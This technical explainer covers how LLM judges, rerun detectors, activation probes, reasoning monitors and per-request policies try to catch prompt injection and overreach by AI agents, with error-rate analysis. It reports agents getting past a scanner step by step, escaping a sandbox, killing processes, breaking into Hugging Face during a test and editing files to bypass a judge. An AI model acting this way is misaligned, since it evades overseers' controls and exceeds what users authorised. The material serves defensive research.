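Removing tool results prevents text planted in an invoice from reaching the judge. The judge can often do without them, because emailing the customer file doesn't fit the request "enter this week's invoices", whatever led the agent to do it. But without tool results, the judge can't check where the details of a call came from. Its input shows that the agent looked up the accountant in the address book but not what the lookup returned, so it can't tell whether the address in the email is the one on file. It also gets only the workbook's name, so it can't check the contents.

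In Anthropic's tests of other arrangements, adding the prose and the results made the judge worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. When the judge saw only the tool calls, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, as one would expect from the argument about identical observations.

The agent still reads every tool result. A separate detector scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about any it finds, so an attack has to get past the detector, divert the agent and then produce a call that the judge accepts.

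| Judge | What it receives | What it decides | If the call fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | The conversation, including tool results | Whether each instruction contributes to a user task | Stops the call and returns a warning |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's objective, the agent's reasoning and its calls | Whether the agent has left the objective | Flags the run so that software can halt it |
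| User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the action | Whether the action serves the goal | Vetoes the action and gives feedback |
| Auto mode | The user's messages and the tool calls | Whether the user authorised the action | Blocks the call and gives a reason |

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of calls: 10,000 real calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, such as pushing code to an untrusted server.

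| | Legitimate calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach let through (52 real cases) | Exfiltration let through (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can only release calls that the filter has flagged, so it reduces wrongful blocks but lets more exfiltration attempts through. Out of 10,000 legitimate calls, the filter would flag 850 and the reasoning step would release 810 of them. It would also release 39 of the 982 exfiltration attempts that the filter had caught.

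The 17% is far less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. (6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of cases, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs.) The set also includes only overreach that employees noticed, and the cases they missed could well be harder for a judge to catch too.

### Taking related consent as permission

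In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had typed "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as covering later actions. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

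The judge can easily make the same mistake with the totals-only email. The manager's message contains "send", "accountant" and "Q3", and the call sends something from Q3 to the accountant. To block it, the judge has to detect that her request covers the operation and the recipient but not the other contents of the file.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this kind of boundary. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but its scope takes some working out. One request is to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in a list that also holds jobs for other tickets and other people. The rest concern deleting code branches or stored files, or restarting services. The ticket, owner and environment specified in the request mechanically determine which targets the agent may touch.

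They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and examined the 253 actions that would have changed something. Claude Opus labelled each action as authorised or not, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

| Test | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overreach and real traffic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, the 160 actions that reached the judge | 70.3% | 31.9% |

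Ji and colleagues warn that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's measurements were wrong. In these close cases, the judge blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%), so a block was no evidence that the user hadn't authorised the action. Some of the 22 are repeat attempts at a command that the judge had already blocked, which inflates the second rate somewhat.

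The missing tool results probably explain part of this. To check whether a job belongs to the user, the judge would need the list of jobs, which is a tool result. Ji and colleagues also found signs that the judge reacts to how sweeping a command looks. It missed precise deletions of one wrong target more often than commands with many targets, although part of that difference came from the mix of tasks.

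The other 93 actions never reached the judge. The test projects contained files that recorded the state of jobs and stored objects, and the agent edited these files directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, so all 51 unauthorised edits went through. A DLP sensor has the same gap in coverage when it isn't on the route the data takes. Later review through version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but less so for a file that controls a running system.

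### When the permission is explicit

Judges can do much better when the permission is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept each operation and its arguments fixed and changed only the evidence of authorisation. For example, a refund might be backed by an active delegation in one version and a revoked one in another. Half of the 160 test cases were permitted and half forbidden, so a judge that always gave the same answer would get half of them wrong.

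Two of the eight judges, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning and GPT-OSS Safeguard, were right on all 160. The judges that did worst had less suitable instructions or were worse at telling permitted operations from forbidden ones. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, and Nemotron allowed 58. The two perfect scores suggest that a capable judge can apply a written grant of permission, and that much of auto mode's difficulty comes from working out what a short request covers. The comparison with auto mode is loose because the tests used different models and tasks.

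Perfect scores on these cases didn't guarantee good results elsewhere. On 1,215 requests taken from public access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Requiring both models to approve a request would have prevented Qwen's one wrong approval but wrongly denied 171 more permitted requests.

Jing and colleagues also show that a count of blocked calls can make a judge look better than it is. With one output format, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 cases only because it failed to produce a usable answer, and the software blocks a call when there is no answer. It let through only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers constrained the format, the model still stopped all 80 forbidden operations and let through 71 of the permitted ones.

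### How many blocks are right

Unauthorised calls are rare in ordinary work, so most of the calls a judge blocks can be authorised even if its false-positive rate is very low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are unauthorised. At auto mode's published rates, the judge would block about eight of those 10 (83%) and about 40 of the 9,990 authorised calls (0.4%). Only about one in six blocked calls would be unauthorised, and about two unauthorised calls would get through.

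| Unauthorised calls per 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Missed | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 17 | 68% |

At these rates, the judge is about 208 times as likely to block an unauthorised call as a legitimate one. That exceeds the ratio of 99 that automatic blocking needed in the example of the 1,000 emails, where one email in 100 was unauthorised. If only one call in 1,000 is unauthorised, the ratio has to exceed 999. In 10,000 such calls, the judge would make about 42 errors, while allowing everything would make 10.

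Counting the errors equally makes little sense here, though, because a wrong block usually just makes the agent retry once. With 40 wrong blocks for every 8.3 right ones, the judge is worth having if a missed call does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong block. Leaking a customer file easily does that much more harm than a retry.

A larger weakness is that the calculation combines rates from two different datasets. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees, whereas the 17% miss rate comes from 52 selected incidents. If the true miss rate is between 9% and 30%, the judge still makes seven to nine correct blocks, but it lets one to three unauthorised calls through. A finance department's requests could also be vaguer than a programmer's. If that raised the false-positive rate to 1%, wrong blocks would rise from 40 to 100.

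### Compared with people clicking "approve"

Without auto mode, prompts often go to a person who has stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August to justify the new default, reports several comparisons between auto mode and human review. The figures are Anthropic's own, although outside firms did some of the work.

In the main study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and at one point replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the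 session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is good evidence that people stop reading repetitive prompts. It probably overstates how careless they are at work, since the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while most of auto mode's misses involve disputed consent, so the 89% applies to a different problem. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the study.

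In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because most permission prompts concern safe commands and deserve approval, while users can reject harmless plans because they want the work done differently. The study with the planted command is much stronger evidence.

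Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the judge is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But if each session sent about 26 calls to the judge and its false-positive rate were 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a denial even if every call were authorised.

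Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with no permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to block. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer shortly before the results came out.

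Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. When auto mode launched, he had said he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections far more than a judge whose answers can vary.

### Destination checks and hard denials

By August, Anthropic had given the judge some of the facts it originally lacked. Auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, because a push that is routine in a team's private repository can be a leak in a public one. The judge also receives the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted work. Anthropic still withholds the agent's prose from the judge.

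The safety company Apollo Research tested the strengthened judge with synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a set it had withheld. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Anthropic also introduced hard denials for actions that the judge should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can also add their own prohibitions.

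This helps with the forbidden request, which a judge of the user's wishes would let through. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, gives some idea of how much weight auto mode puts on those wishes. To get the agent to propose each call, *Ajar* put an instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and recorded whether auto mode allowed the call. With the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. A judge that looks for the user's authorisation should give explicit instructions a lot of weight, but the manager's instruction is explicit too. If her company adds a hard denial for sending customer-level records to outside firms, her request is no longer enough to get the call allowed. The judge then only has to recognise that the attachment contains such records, which it may not be able to do from a file name.

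Auto mode now covers far more work than it did at launch. It became the default for Claude Code users on several paid plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Anthropic's published figures still come only from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the judge handles an office request such as the manager's.

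### Intent-aware DLP

DLP vendors have begun to sell a similar judge in their products. In November 2026, Bedrock Data announced that its Agent DLP now infers the business purpose behind a user's request and compares the agent's behaviour with that purpose and the company's policy. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the product judges each action in light of earlier ones, then reviews the whole session. It can run inside agents such as Claude Code and Codex or at a gateway that their calls pass through, and security teams write its policies in ordinary language.

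In theory, this combination could handle all four of the accountant's emails, because the product has both the manager's request and the company's policy. Reviewing the session could also catch the spreadsheet of combined salary data. The product can mask sensitive data instead of blocking the call, so the accountant might still get her totals with the customers' details hidden.

These are the vendor's claims, and the only evidence for them in Help Net Security is customers' endorsements, with no error rates or independent measurements. Bedrock Data must infer a purpose from the manager's message, which is the same step where auto mode's judge makes most of its mistakes, and the announcement doesn't explain how Bedrock Data avoids them.

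## Inferring purpose from behaviour, reruns and recorded reasoning

If a monitor can't work out what the manager's message covers, it can look for evidence in the agent itself. It can examine the steps that led to a call, run the agent again without the user's request, measure the model's internal state, or read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so inferring a purpose from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent works, and each method makes a different one.

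### Scoring a whole session

A monitor can infer more from a read followed by a send than from either step alone. If the assistant only opens the customer file, no data has left the company. If it only sends an email, a scanner may not recognise the contents, as with the reworded sentence about the ferry operator. But an email the assistant sends just after opening the customer file probably draws on that file, whatever the email's wording. To make this connection, a monitor needs only the log of tool calls, which the application running the agent already has.

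As with data lineage, the order of the steps doesn't prove that they are connected. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a flat log can't show whether an email's recipient or body came from a web page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

One simple way to score a session is by how unusual its steps are:

*S* = −Σ log₁₀ P(*aₜ* | *aₜ*₋₁)

*P* is how often step *aₜ* followed step *aₜ*₋₁ in past sessions. Suppose that after opening an invoice, the assistant searched for the customer file once in 1,000 times. After that search it looked up a contact 20% of the time, and after looking up a contact it sent an email 90% of the time. In the planted-line history it takes these three steps in a row, with a combined probability of 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.00018, so the session scores 3.7. Entering the invoice after opening it, which happens 97% of the time, scores 0.01.

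Like behavioural analytics in DLP products, this score also marks new but legitimate tasks as unusual. The first time the manager asks the assistant to check an invoice and then send the customer file to a new auditor, the session again scores 3.7. If the assistant follows a planted instruction in one of every 1,000 sessions, and does a new but legitimate task that scores as high in five, then five out of six alarms will be false.

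A monitor can avoid part of this problem by comparing the session with what the user or the company has forbidden, rather than with what is usual. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor. During limited use by staff, an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods did things that OpenAI's tests hadn't anticipated. In one case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model got past the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

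OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity.

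That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate. One miss was a command to kill every process the model could reach on a machine. The command did nothing because it timed out, so the low severity may be partly due to luck. OpenAI also writes that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to matter.

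For the accountant's email, this kind of monitor has a clear advantage over the rarity score. The new auditor's request breaks no constraint, so there is no reason to stop it. But the monitor still has to decide whether "send our accountant the Q3 totals" is a constraint against sending anything else, and auto mode's judge often gets this wrong.

### Running the agent again without the request

If an agent is following a planted instruction, it should make the same call even when the user's request is missing. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a detector on this idea. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run the model a second time. On the manager's request to enter this week's invoices, it would work like this:

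1. The assistant reads the invoices and proposes its next call. The software holds the call back.
2. The software gives the same model the text of the invoices and any other tool results, but without the manager's request or the assistant's earlier calls. In their place is a neutral task, roughly "summarise this content and follow any instructions in it".
3. If the model proposes tool calls in this masked run, the software stores them without running them.
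4. The software compares the call it held back with every stored call. It turns each one into a short description and then into a vector of numbers, and stops the assistant if the cosine similarity of any pair exceeds 0.8.

The software keeps the stored calls for the rest of the session because the two runs can make the same call at different times. The real assistant may enter all the invoices before it sends the email, while the masked run has no invoices to enter and follows the planted instruction immediately.

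| History | What the agent reads | Calls in the masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | File names, the accountant's address | None | Email goes out |
| Totals only | The customer file, the accountant's address | None | Email goes out |
| Planted line | An invoice that tells it to email the file | Email to the accountant | MELON stops the assistant |
| Forbidden request | File names, the accountant's address | None | Email goes out |

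In the planted-line history, MELON might even act before the email, since both runs probably search for the customer file first.

The totals-only row shows why MELON can't detect overreach. It treats a call as suspicious if

P(*a* | request, content) ≈ P(*a* | content)

or in other words, if the request makes little difference to whether the agent makes the call. When the assistant overreaches, the request makes a great deal of difference. The assistant emails the accountant because the manager asked for the totals, and without her message it wouldn't email anyone. The same is true of the plain request, so the two look alike to MELON. Zhu and colleagues also assume that every user's task is legitimate, which rules out the forbidden request from the start.

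MELON could flag overreach only if the agent had read instructions calling for it. Such instructions don't always come from an attacker. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a public coding benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted them on GitHub. A masked run on the benchmark's instructions might well have proposed the same submission.

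MELON can also block a legitimate email because it compares emails only by recipient. It ignores the subject and body so that small differences in wording don't hide a match. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to enter the invoices and send the accountant the totals. The assistant ignores the planted line and tries to send only the totals, but the masked run proposes an email to the same address, so the calls match and MELON stops the email.

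### MELON's results and cost

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models. The table below shows the results with GPT-4o. Its last column is for a version that also repeats the user's request to the agent after each tool result.

| | No defence | MELON | MELON with repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 80.41% | 68.04% | 76.29% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 69.08% | 58.78% | 68.72% |
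| Attacks that succeeded, average of four types | 16.06% | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| Attacks that succeeded, strongest type | 51.03% | 0.95% | 1.27% |

MELON stops nearly all of these attacks. It roughly doubles the cost of calling the model, but the two runs can happen at the same time, so the user doesn't wait much longer. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B are now old models.

The drop in completed tasks is harder to accept. With no attack, the agent completed 12 fewer of the 97 tasks with the plain version of MELON than without it. MELON raised false alarms on nine tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.28%, so at least three of the lost tasks must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to act on instructions in a document. For example, one user asked it to pay a bill, and the account to pay was listed in the bill.

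Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks because the agent acts on unverified instructions. They have a point, since a forged invoice works this way. But paying bills is ordinary work for a finance assistant, and MELON cannot distinguish a document that the user told the agent to follow from one that hijacked it. Even if it caught every attack, a detector with this false-positive rate would flag attacked tasks only about 11 times as often as clean ones, far below the ratio of 99 that automatic blocking needed in the 1,000-email example. The false-positive rate would be lower for an assistant that seldom takes instructions from documents.

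Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON across the three models. In 48 of them, the attacker only wanted the agent to say something to the user, such as recommending an expensive purchase, so MELON had no tool call to compare. This gap matters less for detecting exfiltration, which usually needs a tool call.

They also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses *n* masked runs with different neutral tasks and averages their similarity scores. If clean calls score μ on average and the alarm threshold is θ, the false-positive rate is at most

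exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²)

With 100 masked runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, the bound is about 0.03%. But the bound assumes that the masked runs err independently, even though they all use the same model on the same content. If a bill states an amount and an account number, most of the runs will probably propose the same payment. The average for that bill is then above the threshold, and adding more runs makes a false alarm more likely.

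### Signals inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used them to detect what they call task drift, meaning a departure from the user's task that outside text causes. Their tool, TaskTracker, records the activations at the last word of the input twice, once when the model has only the user's request (*x*ᵣ) and once when it also has the outside text (*x*). It then takes the difference:

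Δ = Act(*x*) − Act(*x*ᵣ)

A simple classifier, trained on examples with and without planted instructions, uses Δ to detect whether the text contained one. In the accountant's case, TaskTracker would record the activations for "enter this week's invoices", then again with the invoices attached. An unusual difference between the two would serve as a warning before the assistant made any call.

The classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 across six open models, including on attack types missing from its training data. On a harder private test set with longer documents and subtler attacks, it scored 0.934, rising to 0.989 after retraining.

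These scores reflect the text the model has read. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the signal was about equally strong whether or not the models had carried out the planted instruction. So TaskTracker would flag the planted line even if the assistant ignored it. It would have nothing to flag in the totals-only history, where the extra customer data comes from the assistant's own choice. Abdelnabi and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether the activations capture the meaning of the tasks or just a change in the structure of the text where an instruction begins.

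More recent research has extended the method to agents that take many steps. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers called linear probes on eight open models, the largest of which was Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on AgentDojo applications, attacks and agent instructions that were absent from the training data. The researchers chose each model's best layer from its test results, which slightly inflates those figures. They also rewrote attacks until the attacks succeeded, and the probes still detected them almost perfectly. A model can therefore obey a planted instruction even when its activations clearly show that one is present.

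Two months later, Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that a high AUROC in this kind of test can mean very little. They ignored the model and still reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven facts about the conversation, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result. In AgentDojo, planted instructions appear at predictable points and usually make the text longer, so a probe can score well by learning position and length.

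They then tested the probes on harmless cases that matched the attacks more closely, and trained new probes on data that included such cases. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that each probe flagged across six models.

| Harmless case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
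| Same moment, no planted text | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The last row matters most for an office, where emails are full of sentences like "please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop". The standard probe would flag nearly all of them. The new probe would flag far fewer, but in new applications it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

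The table uses the default threshold, which makes the standard probe look worse than it would be in careful use. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool results, the standard probe caught 79% of successful attacks in familiar applications and the new one caught 95%. If the new probe flags only 1% of normal results in practice, it flags successful attacks about 95 times as often as normal results, just short of the ratio of 99 in the earlier example. Kale and Vishwanath treat the probe as a quick first filter that passes suspicious results to a slower check, rather than as grounds for blocking.

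They also trained an ordinary text filter on the same improved data, and it distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from the matching clean cases at least as well as the probe did. The filter's threshold worked poorly on new applications, where it stopped 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of what these probes detect is in the text itself rather than in any intention the agent has formed.

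Copty and colleagues point out that a company can't use activation-based methods on hosted or third-party models, because it doesn't receive the activations. The provider can probe the activations itself, and according to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic does so on tool results in many of its products. Dong and colleagues suggest feeding the hosted agent's log to a small open model and probing that model instead. In their tests, a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' logs as those models' own probes did. But this measures how Qwen3-8B reacts to the invoice, so it can't show why the company's own assistant sent the email.

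### Reading the recorded reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It can include a reason for a call, and sometimes it is the only evidence that distinguishes two explanations. Suppose the manager asks for the totals and the assistant attaches the customer file. If its reasoning includes "customers_q3.xlsx must be the totals sheet", it made a mistake. If it includes "she only needs the totals, but the whole file will save the accountant time", it overreached. The request, the tool results and the call can be the same in both cases, but the company would want to respond differently to each.

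In OpenAI's account of the blocked scanner, the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was taking those steps to get around the scanner, so nobody had to infer the motive from the steps.

Investigators relied on recorded reasoning after agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test in July 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and they analysed the reasons the agents gave for joining the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answer keys. A record of the files the agents took would have been consistent with either motive.

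That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the agents' stated reasons, and written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. How often it gives the real cause of an action is much less certain. Greenblatt reports which reasons were most common but doesn't report a test of whether they were true. Dong and colleagues found that models often fail to reason explicitly about a planted instruction even when their activations carry a clear sign of it. This is evidence that written reasoning leaves things out, but it doesn't show how often the stated reason for a call is the real one.

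Asking a model about its task is not a reliable substitute. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked models to list the requests they were about to carry out, the answers were often generic, such as "I will provide accurate information", and occasionally included instructions that nobody had given. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may answer better.

An incriminating reason is stronger evidence than an innocent one, because recorded reasoning can leave things out. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails, 10 of them because of an instruction planted in an invoice. Its reasoning mentions the instruction for five of those 10 and for 0.1% of the 990 legitimate emails. A mention then raises the probability that an email followed the planted instruction from 1% to about 83%, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 0.5%.

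| Reasoning | Unauthorised emails | Legitimate emails | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the invoice's instruction | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Doesn't mention it | 5 | 989 | 0.5% |

A mention in the reasoning raises the probability that the email was unauthorised from 1% to 83%, while the absence of one only halves the 1%. A monitor could therefore benefit from using the reasoning to raise alarms, but if it released calls because the reasoning gave an innocent explanation, it would let half of the unauthorised emails through. Auto mode's judge avoids this problem because it never receives the agent's prose.

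An investigator with access to the agent can also test a stated reason by changing what the agent reads. If the reasoning attributes the email to a line in the invoice, she can delete that line, keep the manager's request and run the assistant again. If the assistant no longer sends the email, the line probably caused it. But a model can act differently on the same input, so she would have to run both versions several times and compare how often the assistant sends the file. OpenAI warns that its replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, partly because of this variation and partly because it couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly.

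## Limiting an agent to the actions its task needs

Rerunning the assistant may reveal why it sent the email, but the company has to decide whether to allow the email before it goes out. The company needs to know less about the agent's reasons if it works out in advance which calls the manager's request could require and refuses the rest. If she asks the assistant to enter this week's invoices, that task doesn't require emailing the customer file, so software can block the email without knowing what prompted it. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its job requires.

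### Turning a request into a policy

Systems of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

1. Read the request. A language model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools before the agent opens any outside content.
2. Write the policy. The model lists the tools that the task needs and limits their arguments.
3. Check the policy. A program rejects rules it can't interpret, and a person may review the others.
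4. Enforce the policy. Ordinary code compares each call with the policy and refuses any call that doesn't match.

The order matters because a line in an invoice can't influence a policy that the model wrote before anyone opened the invoice. Such a policy also lasts for only one request, unlike a standing role profile. Suppose the model may also use the names of the company's files and the address book, because the developer trusts both. For the plain request, it might write:

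```
Request: "Send the Q3 customer file to our accountant."

ALLOW   search_files
ALLOW   find_contact
ALLOW   send_email
        IF  to = accountant@ledger.example
        AND attachments = customers_q3.xlsx
        AND search_files and find_contact have already run
REFUSE  everything else
```

The other histories start from their own requests, so each has its own policy.

| History | Request | What the policy allows | Result |
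|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | "Send the Q3 customer file to our accountant" | This file to the accountant | Email goes out |
| Totals only | "Send our accountant the Q3 totals" | Depends on how the model interprets "totals" | Uncertain |
| Planted line | "Enter this week's invoices" | No email at all | Software blocks the email |
| Forbidden request | Same as the plain request | This file to the accountant | Email goes out |

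In the totals-only history, the model has to interpret "totals" before anyone has opened a file. Judging by the file names, customers_q3.xlsx may well be the best source of the Q3 totals, so the policy could permit the attachment it should block. The model could instead ban attachments and have the assistant type the totals into the message, but then the policy has to leave the email body unrestricted, and the assistant could paste customer rows into it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that deriving permissions from a request can be ambiguous.

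The forbidden request gets through because the policy comes from the request itself. Better enforcement code wouldn't prevent this. Even the authorization system in *Agenra* (2026), which checks calls with code that carries mathematical proofs, can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

### Conseca: policies that a person can inspect

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that writes a policy for each request, with a plain-language reason for each rule. In the paper's example, Alice asks an agent to find her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca allows the agent to send an email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting emails because the task doesn't require it. Alice can approve the policy before the agent starts, or an auditor can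 read it afterwards.

The reasons are useful only if they match the rules, and in this example they don't quite. According to the reason, the recipient must be a user on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", such as eve@work.com.attacker.example. If Alice read only the reason, she would approve a looser rule than she thought. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, perhaps automated ones, to check that each reason matches its rule.

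In a test of Conseca, a simple agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 20 file and email tasks. It completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under one that banned every change.

Tsai and Bagdasarian then planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca allowed the forwarding only in the one task where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy that banned only deletion didn't stop the forwarding. The test shows that Conseca can allow an action for one purpose and refuse it for another, though one planted email isn't enough to establish an error rate.

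### Progent: rules that can change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent then receives an error message explaining why, so it can try something else.

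After a tool returns a result, a language model may propose a new policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent accepts the new policy *P*′ automatically if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. To test this, a program called an SMT solver looks for a call that would break the condition. Restricting emails from anyone at ledger.example to the accountant alone passes the test. Adding permission to send email fails it, so Progent asks an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting. A planted line may fool the model that proposes the policy, but it can't expand the agent's permissions without this approval.

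Progent also has fixed policies that apply to every task, and a policy written for one request can't override them. The company could use these to stop the forbidden request by adding a rule against emailing customer files to outside firms. But the rule checks the call's arguments, so it would have to identify a customer file by its name, and an assistant that renamed the file could get past it.

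On AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. With the initial policy frozen, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from the request alone. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

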